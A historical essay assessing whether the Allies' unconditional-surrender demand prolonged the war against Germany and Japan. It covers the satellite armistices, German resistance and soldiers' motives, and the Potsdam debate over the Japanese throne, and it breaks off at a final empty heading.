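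In June 1944 the Soviets asked Finland to declare that it was ready to capitulate. The Finns took this as a demand for unconditional surrender, refused, and halted the Soviet offensive that summer. Under the harsh armistice of 19 September, Finland had to give up territory, lease the Soviets a naval base near Helsinki, pay $300 million in reparations and drive out the German troops in Lapland. But the reparations were half what the Soviets had asked for in the spring, and the Soviets did not occupy the country. Finland kept its elected parliament and its government.

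Bulgaria had never fought the Soviet Union. Its envoys were seeking an armistice from the British and Americans when the Soviet Union declared war on 5 September 1944. The Red Army marched in almost unopposed, and a communist-led coalition seized power on 9 September. Under the armistice of 28 October, Bulgaria had to leave the Greek and Yugoslav land it had occupied, pay reparations and put its army under Soviet command. It received no promise of territory like the one made to Romania over Transylvania.

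Hungary's regent, Miklós Horthy, tried to follow Romania. His envoys accepted preliminary terms in Moscow, and he announced an armistice on 15 October 1944, but the Germans, who had kidnapped his son, quickly replaced Horthy with a Hungarian fascist. A new government under Soviet protection signed the armistice on 20 January 1945. Hungary had to return to its 1937 borders, pay $300 million and raise eight divisions against Germany. The Allies recognized the new government but conceded little else.

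None of the four armistices used the words "unconditional surrender". The satellites that could still fight, or let the Red Army through, got better terms. But the written terms gave little protection afterwards. Romania recovered northern Transylvania, but the communists forced King Michael to abdicate at the end of 1947.

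## Did the demand prolong the war against Germany?

The Allies relaxed the Casablanca demand for Italy and Germany's satellites but held to it for Germany, which kept fighting until May 1945. The historian Rüdiger Overmans estimates that 5.3 million German servicemen died in the war. About 1.2 million of them died in the final battles of 1945, and January 1945 was the German forces' deadliest month, with some 450,000 deaths. A different Allied policy that ended the war even a month sooner might have saved a quarter of a million German soldiers, along with Allied troops, civilians and concentration camp prisoners.

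Thomas Fleming, in History Today's *The Folly of ‘Unconditional Surrender’*, gives a far higher toll. He counts nearly two million dead and wounded on all sides after D-Day, the Allied landing in Normandy on 6 June 1944, and thinks the figure could easily double if it included the Jews whom the Nazis murdered in the last year of the war. But he blames the demand for every death after the landing, as if Germany would have surrendered that June had the Allies offered it terms.

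Anyone who argues that the demand prolonged the war has to say who in Germany would otherwise have ended it sooner, when, and on what terms. Hitler would not have ended it. According to the Australian War Memorial, he refused to allow any surrender and said more than once that the German people did not deserve to survive him. Someone therefore had to overthrow or disobey him. Army officers could try to kill him, commanders could open the front to the Allies, or soldiers could surrender in such numbers that the front collapsed.

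Instead of demanding unconditional surrender, the Allies could have published definite terms, promised ordinary Germans decent treatment, or bargained with a new German government. A promise of food and fair treatment might have persuaded a private to surrender, but it would have meant little to a general who hoped to keep his army.

### Goebbels's use of the demand

The demand announced at Casablanca delighted Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister. Fleming quotes him telling a colleague, "I should never have been able to think up so rousing a slogan." Goebbels reasoned that if the Allies wanted only to destroy Germany, every German had to fight on, whether he liked it or not.

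The best wartime evidence that this argument worked is an assessment by Britain's Joint Intelligence Sub-Committee, which the War Cabinet received on 7 January 1944. Tim Luckhurst's *An Unworkable Policy Which Encourages the Enemy to Fight to the Last*, a study of newspaper coverage of the demand, quotes it. The committee found that few Germans were still optimistic about winning, but Nazi propagandists were telling them to expect no mercy, the disappearance of Germany as a nation, and collective punishment for their leaders' crimes. It concluded that fear of defeat was one of the main reasons why German soldiers and civilians thought the war worth continuing, and that the Allies had increased this fear by never explaining what they meant by the demand.

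The JIC complained mainly that the Allies had not explained the demand, which they could have done without giving it up. The committee could not survey Germans during the war, and it could find out what Goebbels was telling them more easily than how many believed him. It also doubted that an explanation would have much direct effect on Germans who hoped to rebuild a military machine after the defeat. To win them over, the Allies would have had to offer some hope for the German military system, which they had publicly promised to destroy.

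A month later Britain's Chiefs of Staff called the formula "one of the props supporting the German will to resist". They drafted a declaration to the Germans for Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin to issue together, but the three leaders did not issue it. Under the draft, Germany would lose its conquests and answer for the damage it had done. The Allies would punish war criminals but take no mass reprisals, and they would help build a new Germany under the rule of law.

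Goebbels had other material for propaganda besides the demand for unconditional surrender. In his best-known speech, on 18 February 1943, two weeks after the German defeat at Stalingrad, he called for "total war" and dwelt on the danger of a Soviet conquest of Europe. Millions of Germans had served on the eastern front, and many of them knew how their own side had treated people there, so they would have feared Soviet revenge even without the demand made at Casablanca.

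### The German resistance

Admiral Wilhelm Canaris ran the Abwehr, Germany's military intelligence service, and secretly helped officers plotting against Hitler. Fleming reports that when Canaris heard about the demand, he told a deputy that the Allies had taken away the last weapon with which the plotters could have ended the war. The plotters needed generals who commanded troops. A general was more likely to risk his life if he expected Germany to get a better peace without Hitler, which the demand seemed to rule out.

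Fleming also cites Field Marshal Erwin von Witzleben, who had been willing to help depose Hitler. In Fleming's account, Witzleben said after Casablanca that no honourable man could lead the German people into such a situation. But he is a poor example of someone the demand deterred, because in July 1944 he joined the plot to kill Hitler, intending to take command of the armed forces after the coup. The Nazis hanged him that August.

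Some of the conspirators had lost hope of a good peace before Roosevelt announced the demand on 24 January 1943. According to *Underkastelsen utan villkor*, a Swedish article in Svensk Tidskrift, the opposition saw almost no prospect of a peace that Germans would accept by 22 January, when the former ambassador Ulrich von Hassell recorded his thoughts. It had learned through secret contacts abroad that the Allies might break up Germany, and there was already frequent talk of occupation.

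The demand also did not stop the plotters from trying to kill Hitler. On 13 March 1943, seven weeks after Casablanca, officers on the eastern front smuggled a bomb onto his plane, but it failed to explode. Eight days later another officer carried explosives to an exhibition in Berlin, intending to kill himself and Hitler, but Hitler left early. On 20 July 1944 Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg planted a bomb beneath the conference table at Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia. Hitler survived with minor injuries, and the coup in Berlin collapsed that night. Ludwig Beck, a former chief of the army's general staff whom the plotters had chosen as head of state, died before morning.

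The demand could still have discouraged generals who were hesitating. Anne Armstrong interviewed surviving German generals for *Unconditional Surrender: The Impact of the Casablanca Policy upon World War II* (1961) and concluded that the policy had seriously harmed both the resistance and the chances of an earlier peace. The plotters had needed to win over men like these, so their testimony deserves some weight. But they were speaking years after the war, and a general who had served Hitler to the end had an obvious reason to say the Allies had left him no choice.

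The Allies had begun to ignore the German resistance well before Casablanca. In September 1941 Churchill told Eden to keep up a policy of "absolute silence" towards German dissidents, because the slightest contact might disturb the Americans and alarm the Soviets. Labour members of his coalition doubted that there were any real anti-Nazis in Germany. Luckhurst also cites the historian Joachim Fest, who found that the Allies did not even bother to reject the plotters' approaches. The British government would probably have stayed silent even if Roosevelt had never used the phrase "unconditional surrender".

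If the Allies had answered the plotters, the plotters would have asked for a great deal. The Gestapo, Hitler's secret police, investigated the July plot and reported that Stauffenberg's circle had drawn up a list of points for negotiation in May 1944. Under these terms, Germany would regain its eastern border of 1914, which would have taken a large part of Poland, and keep Austria and the Sudetenland, the border region it had taken from Czechoslovakia. The Allies would not occupy Germany, and the German army could go on defending the east. No Allied government would have agreed to this, whatever the Allies had announced at Casablanca. By that summer some of the conspirators expected total defeat in any case, and wanted to kill Hitler mainly to show that some Germans had tried.

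### Why did German soldiers keep fighting?

Much of what historians know about ordinary German soldiers' motives comes from men the Allies captured. The classic study is *Cohesion and Disintegration in the Wehrmacht in World War II* (1948), by the American sociologists Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz, who had worked in Allied intelligence and psychological warfare. It draws heavily on interrogations and opinion polls of prisoners from the western front. Shils and Janowitz found that an infantryman's relationships within his company, which they called his primary group, largely explained why he fought, why he surrendered, and why he responded to some appeals and not others.

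On this account, a statement by Roosevelt about Germany's political future would have made little difference to a soldier whose comrades and sergeant were still beside him. The prisoners may have played down their politics to their captors, though until early 1945 most of those polled said they still trusted Hitler. The study also had little evidence from the eastern front, where Germany lost most of its men.

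Other historians give more weight to belief. According to the historian Stephen Fritz, Omer Bartov argued that soldiers brought Nazi convictions with them into the war, especially in Russia, and that these convictions were decisive even in combat. Such men would have believed Goebbels when he said that the Allies meant to destroy Germany, and would have been slow to believe an Allied promise that Germany would survive.

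German soldiers who wanted to stop fighting were in danger from their own side. According to the Australian War Memorial, in the last weeks of the war the SS and police killed as many as 10,000 people without trial, troops and civilians alike, on suspicion of being cowards or wanting to give up. They had orders to shoot every male in any building that showed a white flag. Some officers confiscated their men's white handkerchiefs, presumably because they thought many of the men were ready to give up despite everything Goebbels had told them about Allied intentions.

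The demand applied equally on both fronts, and Eisenhower offered no better political terms than the Soviets did, but many German soldiers risked their lives to surrender to him instead. The western Allies took about 1.3 million prisoners between D-Day and the end of March 1945, and about 1.5 million more in April alone. That month, 80,000 men of the German Ninth Army disobeyed orders to defend Berlin and tried to fight their way west, and some reached the American lines on the Elbe. Admiral Dönitz, Hitler's successor, kept the war going in the east for another week so that more Germans could escape from the Soviets.

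The comparison is imperfect because by April the western Allies had crossed the Rhine and surrounded whole German armies. Before that, western soldiers met plenty of stubborn resistance. In *Letter from Eisenhower on the Possibility of a German Surrender*, Eisenhower (1945) told Roosevelt on 31 March that even after the Allies broke up a German division, its fragments fought on until they were surrounded, especially paratroopers, tank troops and the SS. He doubted there would ever be a clean-cut surrender in the west.

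Ian Kershaw's *The End* (2011), a history of Germany's last ten months of war, treats the demand as useful to Nazi propagandists but not as the main reason the Germans fought on. Kershaw gives more weight to the structure of Hitler's government. Nobody in Germany had the authority to dismiss Hitler the way the king of Italy had dismissed Mussolini after leading Fascists voted against him. After the July plot, Hitler relied on party leaders whose fate depended on his, while officials and generals went on doing their jobs, partly from duty and partly from fear.

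### Attempts to explain or soften the formula

Roosevelt had tried to reassure ordinary Germans from the start. On 24 December 1943 he told a radio audience that the Allies had no plans to enslave the German people. But this was only a speech by one of the three main Allied leaders, and over the next year his colleagues asked him several times for a more definite assurance.

Stalin was one of the first people to question the formula at the highest level. His government had formally accepted it at the beginning of November 1943, in a declaration reprinted in *General Policy* that committed the Soviet Union, Britain, the United States and China to fight on until their Axis enemies surrendered unconditionally. Four weeks later he met Roosevelt and Churchill at Tehran. Roosevelt's interpreter, Charles Bohlen (1943), noted in his record, *Tehran Conference*, that Stalin doubted that it was wise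 to leave the demand undefined. Stalin thought this merely united the Germans, and that they would give in sooner if the Allies told them exactly what they would have to accept, "no matter how harsh".

The idea then stalled in confusion over who had heard it. The British embassy in Washington proposed that the European Advisory Commission, an Allied committee in London, work out terms to announce to the Germans. In a note that the U.S. State Department printed, the embassy said Stalin had raised the matter with Roosevelt on 29 November. Roosevelt (1943) told Hull that nobody had brought it up in his presence. Bohlen placed Stalin's remarks on the evening of the 28th, when Roosevelt had gone to bed early, so the president may have missed them.

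Churchill, who had heard them, told Roosevelt in a telegram published by the Office of the Historian that he was "by no means certain" the Germans would be reassured if they knew what Stalin had in mind. He had good reason to doubt it, because at the same dinner Stalin had appeared to favor dismembering Germany and had promised to help the Poles move their border west to the Oder, deep inside Germany.

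Churchill later made this his main defence of the demand. In a passage from his memoirs reproduced by the International Churchill Society (2019), he recalled several attempts to draft peace conditions for Germany, which "looked so terrible when set forth on paper" that publishing them would only have made the Germans fight harder. This is a strong answer to Stalin's suggestion, but a weaker one to people who wanted the Allies to promise ordinary Germans that they would not starve or become slaves, since the Allies could have promised that without settling any borders. Churchill also wrote that nobody could claim the Germans had misunderstood the demand in the closing years of the war. The JIC had told his War Cabinet in January 1944 that fear of the demand was having a big effect on the Germans.

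The officers who had to invade France most wanted a statement about the demand, and *Program for Germany*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, describes their efforts to get one. In January 1944 General Barker, on Eisenhower's staff, called it a grave mistake to treat unconditional surrender as "our irreducible demand". General McClure, who ran psychological warfare, asked for permission at least to distinguish between the German leaders and the German people. In March the American Chiefs of Staff urged Roosevelt to restate the demand more reassuringly, but he preferred to leave it as it was.

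Hull agreed with the officers. According to William Meyers's *Notes on The Memoirs of Cordell Hull*, Hull had opposed the demand since Casablanca because he thought it would prolong the war. But other officials in Washington supported the president's position. General Hilldring, who ran civil affairs at the War Department, doubted that the Allies could safely commit to treating the enemy in any particular way. John McCloy, the assistant secretary of war, suggested that the Germans kept fighting because they feared the Red Army, not because of the demand.

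In mid-April Eisenhower and his chief of staff, Walter Bedell Smith, tried again. They wanted the three governments to define unconditional surrender and guarantee law and order in Germany. Eisenhower would then call on the Germans to lay down their arms once his troops were ashore. They hoped this might also produce "a German Badoglio". Hull (1944) told the American embassy in London that the president held "very strongly" to the principle for Germany, but that the generals' case deserved every consideration. Roosevelt said only that nobody should send a reply without his approval.

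By late May Roosevelt was willing to issue a declaration that stressed the certainty of Germany's defeat, but this time the British refused. Churchill thought that if the declaration left out German war crimes, the Germans could later accuse the Allies of bad faith for punishing them, and that listing the crimes would frighten the Germans into fighting harder. The invasion went ahead two weeks later without a statement.

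#### The Morgenthau Plan

In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill met at Quebec and approved a plan by Henry Morgenthau, the American treasury secretary, to turn Germany into a country "primarily agricultural and pastoral in character". The plan leaked. Under pressure from Hull and from Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, Roosevelt said that he had never meant to make Germany wholly agricultural, but he did not say so publicly.

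German newspapers seized on the Allied proposal. One Berlin paper called it a "satanic plan of annihilation", and the Nazi party's own paper told every German that he had a duty to defeat these "plans of destruction". Propagandists had mostly been guessing at what unconditional surrender might mean, but now they could point to an actual proposal. They told soldiers that it was better to die than to live in a conquered Germany, and that killing enough Allied soldiers would get Germany better terms. The promise of better terms was hard to reconcile with the claim that the Allies would never offer any.

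The leak is also weak evidence against Stalin's idea that announcing harsh terms would work better than announcing none. The Germans heard some of the harshest terms under discussion and did not surrender. But Stalin had proposed a joint announcement that told them exactly what they would have to accept, and Morgenthau's plan was neither joint nor final.

The German army recovered that autumn. The Combined Intelligence Committee's *Prospects of a German Collapse or Surrender* (1944) concluded in late November that Germany had, for the moment, established cohesive fronts in both east and west. Much of the recovery had little to do with Morgenthau. The Allies had outrun their supplies, their airborne attack in the Netherlands had failed, and German troops were now defending their own border.

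On 20 November Eisenhower asked urgently for some way to weaken German resistance. He attributed the resistance to the army's iron discipline, the Nazi party's grip on the country, and propaganda that had convinced the Germans that unconditional surrender meant the destruction of their nation. Roosevelt proposed a statement that the Allies did not seek to destroy or devastate Germany. Churchill and the War Cabinet objected that it would look like weakness while the front was at a standstill, and that the Germans' real fear was conquest by the Russians. Churchill told the president that he would "remain set on unconditional surrender which is where you put me."

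Roosevelt turned down his generals in the spring, and Churchill turned down Roosevelt in May and again in November. The three leaders finally issued a joint statement at Yalta in February 1945. They said they did not mean to destroy the German people, and Germans could hope for a decent life once the Allies had rooted out Nazism and militarism. The Germans fought on for another twelve weeks, but by the time of the statement the Red Army was already on the Oder and Goebbels had had two years to explain the demand in his own way.

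Eisenhower's propagandists had more success with individual soldiers, to whom they could make promises. They dropped or fired safe-conduct passes into the German lines. Each pass carried Eisenhower's signature and promised food, medical attention and removal from the danger zone. More prisoners had seen this pass than any other Allied leaflet, and many had carried their copies for weeks. Nobody can say how many of these men would have surrendered anyway. But from the summer of 1944, a German private in the west could know fairly well what would happen to him if he gave up, while his government had no such assurance.

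### Would another policy have ended the war sooner?

Unlike a promise of decent treatment, a general offer to negotiate would have risked helping Germany divide the Allies. In a 1943 forecast printed in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, Diplomatic Papers*, Allied planners expected Germany to seek a negotiated peace and keep trying to divide its enemies. In March 1945 Karl Wolff, a senior SS general in Italy, began secret talks in Switzerland with Allen Dulles, an American intelligence officer, hoping that a separate peace might break up the alliance. The talks concerned only the surrender of German forces in Italy, but Stalin accused the western Allies of bargaining behind his back, and he and Roosevelt exchanged angry messages. When Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, offered the western Allies a separate surrender in April, Churchill told Stalin immediately.

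An open negotiation with German generals in 1943 would have been much more dangerous for the alliance, because Stalin was still waiting for the landing in France and had more cause to suspect a deal. It is hard to say whether he would have made his own deal, but if he had, the Germans could have moved much of their eastern army to France, and the war in the west might well have lasted longer.

The best clue to what kept the war going is how quickly Germany surrendered after Hitler died. Within eight days, German officers under Dönitz had signed a surrender on every front. They accepted the same Allied demand that was supposed to have made surrender impossible, though by then they had almost nothing left to defend. A writer in The New York Review of Books thinks it very likely that Hitler's death, more than the loss of Berlin, freed the generals to surrender.

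The strongest evidence against the demand concerns propaganda. British intelligence and Eisenhower both believed that Goebbels was using it effectively, and the Allies would have given up little by jointly promising decent treatment early in 1944. Such a promise might have led some soldiers in the west to surrender sooner. But it would not have removed Hitler or the execution squads, and it would have done little to ease Germans' fear of the Red Army, so it would probably have shortened the war by a few weeks at most. Loyalty to comrades, the regime's terror and fear of the Soviets seem to have influenced ordinary soldiers more than the demand did.

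The evidence about the demand's effect on the German resistance is thinner. The demand probably discouraged some generals, but it did not stop the men who were willing to act, and the Allies would not have accepted most of the terms those men wanted. It would have mattered most if Stauffenberg's bomb had killed Hitler on 20 July 1944, because Beck would then have asked for terms and the Allies would have refused. Beck might have surrendered anyway, as Dönitz did, or fought on in the hope of a better offer. About half of Germany's military deaths in the war came after 20 July.

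## Did the demand prolong the war against Japan?

Germany surrendered within eight days of Hitler's death. Japan had no dictator blocking surrender, and by June 1945 some of its leaders were looking for a way to end the war, but Japan did not offer to surrender until 10 August. By then American bombers had set fire to 66 Japanese cities, and two atomic bombs had killed, or would soon kill, between 100,000 and 200,000 people. Critics of the Casablanca demand argue that the Allies could have avoided much of this by promising Japan that it could keep its emperor.

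### Who could end the war in Tokyo?

The historian Richard Frank writes in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Ending the Pacific War* that eight men could decide whether Japan went on fighting. Six of them sat on the Supreme War Council: Prime Minister Kantaro Suzuki, Foreign Minister Shigenori Togo, Army Minister Korechika Anami, Navy Minister Mitsumasa Yonai, Army Chief of Staff Yoshijiro Umezu and Navy Chief of Staff Soemu Toyoda. The other two were Emperor Hirohito and his closest adviser, Koichi Kido.

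The council could adopt a policy only if all six agreed. Togo was its only civilian, as American Heritage points out, and the rest were serving or retired generals and admirals. The army could also bring down a government it disliked. The army minister had to be a serving general, so if he resigned and the army refused to name a successor, the cabinet fell. The army had ended Yonai's premiership that way in 1940. Peacemakers also had reason to fear for their lives. Rebel soldiers had shot Suzuki in 1936 and left him for dead.

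The emperor was sovereign under the constitution and commanded the armed forces, but by custom he approved what his ministers had already agreed. Historians disagree about how passive he was. Herbert Bix portrays him as an active war leader, and Noriko Kawamura as a conflicted man who wanted to be a constitutional monarch on the British model. Either way, a divided council gave him nothing to approve, so he had to break with custom to settle the matter himself.

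Kido watched politics on the emperor's behalf. According to the U.S. Naval Institute (1955), when he saw that Japan was losing, he decided that he could preserve the *kokutai*, or national polity, only by helping to end the war. Everyone in the government wanted to preserve the *kokutai*, but they disagreed about what it was. A group of peace planners around Rear Admiral Sokichi Takagi distinguished a narrow sense, the survival of the imperial house, from a wider sense that included the emperor's powers to rule under the constitution of 1889. The army's independence from civilian control rested on those powers.

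Frank's *Ending the Asia-Pacific War* describes the Japanese military's plan for winning a better peace, called *Ketsu Go*, or Operation Decisive. Its planners assumed that the Americans had plenty of weapons but little patience, and would negotiate if Japan defeated the first landing on its home islands or inflicted enough losses. Japanese staff officers correctly guessed that the Americans would land in southern Kyushu. By August they had fourteen divisions and eleven brigades on the island, and Japan had kept back some 10,700 aircraft, many for suicide attacks.

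Early in June the council and other leaders approved this plan in front of the emperor. In papers for the meeting, staff also warned that by 1946 the food shortage would threaten the lives of much of the population. That month Kido suggested that the emperor ask a third country to mediate. Under his proposal, Japan might give up its conquests and disarm for a time, but the Allies would not occupy or reform it. The council agreed to approach the Soviet Union, which was still neutral in the Pacific, but never settled what terms to offer.

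### From Cairo to Potsdam

At Cairo in November 1943, Roosevelt, Churchill and Chiang Kai-shek set out for the first time what defeat would mean for Japan. In the Cairo Declaration they promised to fight until Japan surrendered unconditionally, and to take away its overseas conquests, including Manchuria, Formosa (now Taiwan) and Korea. They did not mention an occupation, war crimes trials or the emperor. *Unconditional Surrender, Demobilization, and the Atomic Bomb* (Pearlman, 1996) reports that Roosevelt and Chiang also agreed to let the Japanese at home "work out their own destiny" once the Allies had broken Japan's military power.

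Pearlman finds that American officials understood the Casablanca demand in two ways. Career diplomats and the army's staff generally took it to mean that the victors would dictate terms without bargaining. Political appointees at the State Department tended to think it meant that Japan would agree in advance to whatever terms the victors chose. Officials who took the first view could publish their terms and still call the surrender unconditional, but those who took the second could publish almost nothing.

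By 1945 Washington wanted much more from Japan than it had at Cairo. *Roundtable XXIII-18* (Stoler, Guthrie-Shimizu and colleagues, 2022) is a debate about *Unconditional*, Marc Gallicchio's history of the American argument over Japan's surrender. One reviewer, Tsuyoshi Hasegawa, describes a policy paper that a joint committee of the State, War and Navy departments adopted on 11 June. Under this plan the Allies would take supreme authority in Japan, suspend the emperor's powers and introduce democratic reforms, but work through Japanese officials. It was still undecided whether Japan would keep its monarchy afterwards.

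### How the promise about the throne disappeared

Harry Truman became president when Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945. On 8 May he called for the unconditional surrender of Japan's armed forces, a narrower demand than Roosevelt's. Joseph Grew, the acting secretary of state, had been ambassador in Tokyo for almost ten years before the war, and he wanted Truman to soften the demand further. On 28 May he told Truman that the greatest obstacle to surrender was the Japanese belief that it would end the monarchy. He suggested announcing that the Japanese could choose their own political system.

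Truman replied that he had been thinking along the same lines and sent Grew to consult the military leaders. The next day Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Secretary of the Navy James Forrestal and General Marshall accepted the idea but thought the timing was wrong, for military reasons that Grew did not record. Hasegawa believes they were waiting to see whether the atomic bomb would work.

It is unclear how much Grew's statement would have conveyed in Tokyo. Gallicchio thinks Eugene Dooman, who drafted it, was so vague about the throne that a Japanese reader would have had to be "clairvoyant" to find a promise there. Hasegawa replies that two assistant secretaries of state, Dean Acheson and Archibald MacLeish, attacked the draft fiercely, so they must have seen some concession in it. Both may be right, because Acheson and MacLeish knew what Grew was hoping for, while the Japanese would have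 had only the text.

Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, also urged him to modify the demand at a White House meeting on 18 June. Leahy thought a blockade would defeat Japan without an invasion, and Pearlman adds that the navy's leaders disliked unconditional surrender because it implied a long occupation. But Marshall wanted to keep the phrase and explain it, because he thought dropping it might make the Japanese think the Americans were losing their resolve.

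Stimson took over from Grew as the main advocate of an assurance. On 2 July he told Truman in a memorandum, *Proposed Program for Japan*, that once American troops landed they would have to go through with "an even more bitter finish fight than in Germany". He therefore proposed to warn the Japanese first and give them time to react. He enclosed a draft declaration. Under its twelfth paragraph, the government that Japan would need before the Allies left might include "a constitutional monarchy under the present dynasty", if the world was satisfied that such a government would never again aspire to aggression. Stimson thought this clause would substantially improve the chances that Japan would accept.

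Even this was a cautious promise. It did not mention Hirohito himself, and the Allies would judge whether Japan had met the condition. But Acheson and MacLeish considered it appeasement because they believed the throne was a source of Japanese militarism.

James Byrnes, who became secretary of state in early July, showed the draft to Cordell Hull. Hull had opposed the Casablanca demand because he thought it would prolong the war with Germany, but he did not want to relax it for Japan at this point. Hull's comments, which Grew (1945) cabled to Byrnes on 16 July, were that nobody knew whether the offer would work, and that if it failed, it would encourage the Japanese and lead to "terrible political repercussions" in the United States. He suggested waiting for the climax of the bombing and for the Soviet Union to enter the war. By the next day, Byrnes had agreed to delay the declaration and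 to leave out any commitment of this kind.

Truman and Byrnes were by then at Potsdam, outside Berlin, to confer with Churchill and Stalin. The Joint Chiefs of Staff discussed Stimson's draft there on 17 July. A committee of senior officers had objected to the sentence about the dynasty, fearing that the emperor's devotees might suspect a plan to replace Hirohito with a relative, and that Japanese radicals might read it as a commitment to emperor worship. According to the Office of the Historian's *Joint Chiefs of Staff Minutes*, Leahy told his colleagues that people "on a political level" had already considered removing the sentence. Marshall asked only that the Allies not threaten the emperor before the fighting ended, because they might need him to order Japanese troops overseas to stop.

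On 18 July Leahy (1945) sent Truman the chiefs' recommendation to replace the sentence about the monarchy with a promise that the Japanese could choose their own form of government, subject to guarantees against further aggression. Leahy signed it although he had wanted an assurance about the monarchy a month earlier. Hasegawa finds the committee's reasoning weak, since hardly any radicals in Japan were in a position to object to the throne. He takes Leahy's remark as a sign that Truman and Byrnes had already made up their minds.

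Stimson accepted the new wording but tried once more on 24 July. According to his diary, he told Truman that reassuring the Japanese about the dynasty might "make or mar their acceptance". Truman had already sent the text to Chiang for approval, so Stimson asked Truman to watch for signs that the Japanese were hesitating over this point and to reassure them privately if they were. Truman said he would take care of it.

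The Allies issued the Potsdam Declaration on 26 July in the names of Truman, Churchill and Chiang. Their terms were an occupation, complete disarmament, trials of war criminals, and the loss of Japan's empire. In return, Japanese soldiers could go home, the country could keep its peaceful industries, and the Allies would leave once the Japanese had freely established a peaceful and responsible government. The declaration ended with a call for the unconditional surrender of "all the Japanese armed forces" and a threat of "prompt and utter destruction" if Japan refused (Truman and Churchill, 1945, *Proclamation by the Heads of Governments*). It did not mention the emperor.

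#### Why did Truman leave it out?

Gallicchio argues that the quarrel over the emperor continued the domestic fight over the New Deal, Roosevelt's programme of economic reform. Conservatives such as Stimson and the former president Herbert Hoover thought Japan would return to decent behaviour once the militarists had gone. Many also feared that a longer war would let the Soviet Union expand in Asia. New Dealers thought the throne helped generals and industrialists oppress the rest of the country, and they wanted to be free to remake Japan. Truman agreed with them that Hirohito was more than a figurehead, and he refused to make a promise that might limit the occupation.

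This would explain why such a hedged clause caused so much anger. Hasegawa objects that Gallicchio divides the two sides too neatly, since Dooman, whose critics accused him of appeasement, had drafted the plan for democratic reforms. Hasegawa thinks Truman mainly wanted retribution for Pearl Harbor, and that the atomic bomb let him refuse to compromise and still hope to finish the war before Stalin joined it. Hasegawa also believes Truman and Byrnes expected Japan to reject the declaration.

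Truman certainly planned the declaration around the bomb. In *The Conduct of the War with Japan*, Stimson (1945) had asked for an early warning, but his diary shows that Byrnes put him off on 17 July with a timetable Truman had apparently approved. On 23 July Truman told Stimson he would issue the declaration as soon as he knew the date of the atomic attack. The order to use the bomb went out on 25 July, the day before the declaration. But Acheson and MacLeish had attacked the clause before the bomb's first test on 16 July, so the bomb can't be the whole explanation.

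### The Togo-Sato cables

American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages throughout. According to a CIA article on the Japanese peace feelers of 1945, most were local initiatives with at most tacit approval from Tokyo. The approach to Moscow was the exception. Togo told his ambassador there, Naotake Sato, to arrange for Prince Fumimaro Konoe, a former prime minister, to come as the emperor's special envoy. Sato thought the idea was hopeless and kept asking what terms Japan would accept.

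On 17 July Togo (1945) wrote that Japan would end the war if the Allies recognized its "honor and existence", but would fight to the bitter end if they insisted on unconditional surrender. Sato (1945), who had advised something very close to unconditional surrender, replied on 18 July that he had always assumed an exception for the throne. He wrote that if Japan could preserve its form of government, everything else was "a matter of degree". Sato's terms were close to the bargain Grew and Stimson had in mind.

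Togo answered on 21 July that Japan could not accept unconditional surrender "in any situation", and added that he had fully understood Sato's telegram. He also declined to name any conditions, "on account of internal and external relations". Frank thinks this exchange refutes the argument that Japan fought on until Hiroshima only because the Allies had not guaranteed the throne. If Togo had wanted such a guarantee above all else, we would expect him to have mentioned it in this reply.

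Frank's reading is persuasive as a description of the Japanese government's position. It is less persuasive about Togo's own position, because on 9 August he proposed almost exactly Sato's formula to the council. In July he could not endorse that formula because he lacked the army's consent.

On 25 July, the day before the Potsdam Declaration, Togo sent Sato a cable that better supports the view that the demand prolonged the war. Togo had noticed a broadcast in which an American naval officer, Captain Ellis Zacharias, told the Japanese that they could surrender unconditionally and still enjoy the benefits of the Atlantic Charter, which recognized every people's right to choose its own government. He wrote that Japan had "no objection to a peace based on the Atlantic Charter", but that the difficulty was the Allies' insistence on "the formality of unconditional surrender". If they kept insisting,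 he said, Japan would have to hold out until it collapsed "because of this one point alone".

Togo appears to be saying that the war continued because of the phrase "unconditional surrender", but he was also giving Sato arguments to use on the Soviets, so he had a reason to make Japan sound agreeable. A peace based on the Charter's principles could have meant many things, and nothing in the cable indicates that Anami or Umezu had agreed to an occupation.

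American officials drew opposite conclusions from these messages. Stimson, Forrestal and Stimson's deputy, John McCloy, thought Japan was close to surrender and that an assurance might be enough. Byrnes concluded that the United States would have to use the bomb. Surprisingly, Grew was also sceptical. According to the National WWII Museum's *Pretty Little Phrases*, he thought Konoe's mission was a ploy to exploit American war-weariness.

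### The council splits

Togo's ministry found some comfort in the Potsdam Declaration because the Allies demanded unconditional surrender only from the armed forces. But the declaration left Togo unsure what would happen to the emperor, and he was still hoping for an answer from Moscow. Suzuki publicly dismissed the declaration with the word *mokusatsu*, which the Allies took as a rejection.

An American plane dropped the first atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August. The army refused to believe the bomb was atomic without an investigation, and Toyoda argued that the Americans could not have many of them. These doubts were reasonable, because Japan had tried to build an atomic bomb itself and they knew how hard it was to make the material. On 8 August Sato went to see Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, expecting a reply about Konoe's mission. Molotov read him a declaration of war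 instead, and Soviet troops entered Manchuria within hours.

The council met on the morning of 9 August to discuss ending the war. Togo argued for accepting the Potsdam Declaration on one condition, that Japan keep the imperial institution. Anami, Umezu and Toyoda wanted three more: Japan would disarm its own forces and try its own war criminals, and the Allies would not occupy the country. During the meeting the council learned that the second atomic bomb had hit Nagasaki, but none of the three changed his position.

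Suzuki reported the four conditions to Kido as the council's decision, presumably because all six members could support them, and Kido accepted them. Frank thinks it possible that Kido and the emperor still agreed with the generals, but more likely that they feared the army would disobey a surrender on any weaker terms. That afternoon Konoe, the emperor's brother Prince Takamatsu and the former foreign minister Mamoru Shigemitsu persuaded Kido that the Allies would treat four conditions as a refusal. The emperor then adopted Togo's position.

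Anami meanwhile told the cabinet that the Americans had a hundred atomic bombs and that Tokyo might be next, though he still wanted to fight on. Late that night the council met again in front of the emperor. Umezu insisted that the army could still smash an invasion despite the unwelcome Soviet attack. Baron Kiichiro Hiranuma, president of the Privy Council, warned that continuing the war might cause more unrest at home than ending it. Suzuki then broke with custom and asked the emperor to choose. In the early hours of 10 August the emperor chose Togo's proposal to surrender on a single condition.

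### The bombs or the Soviet attack?

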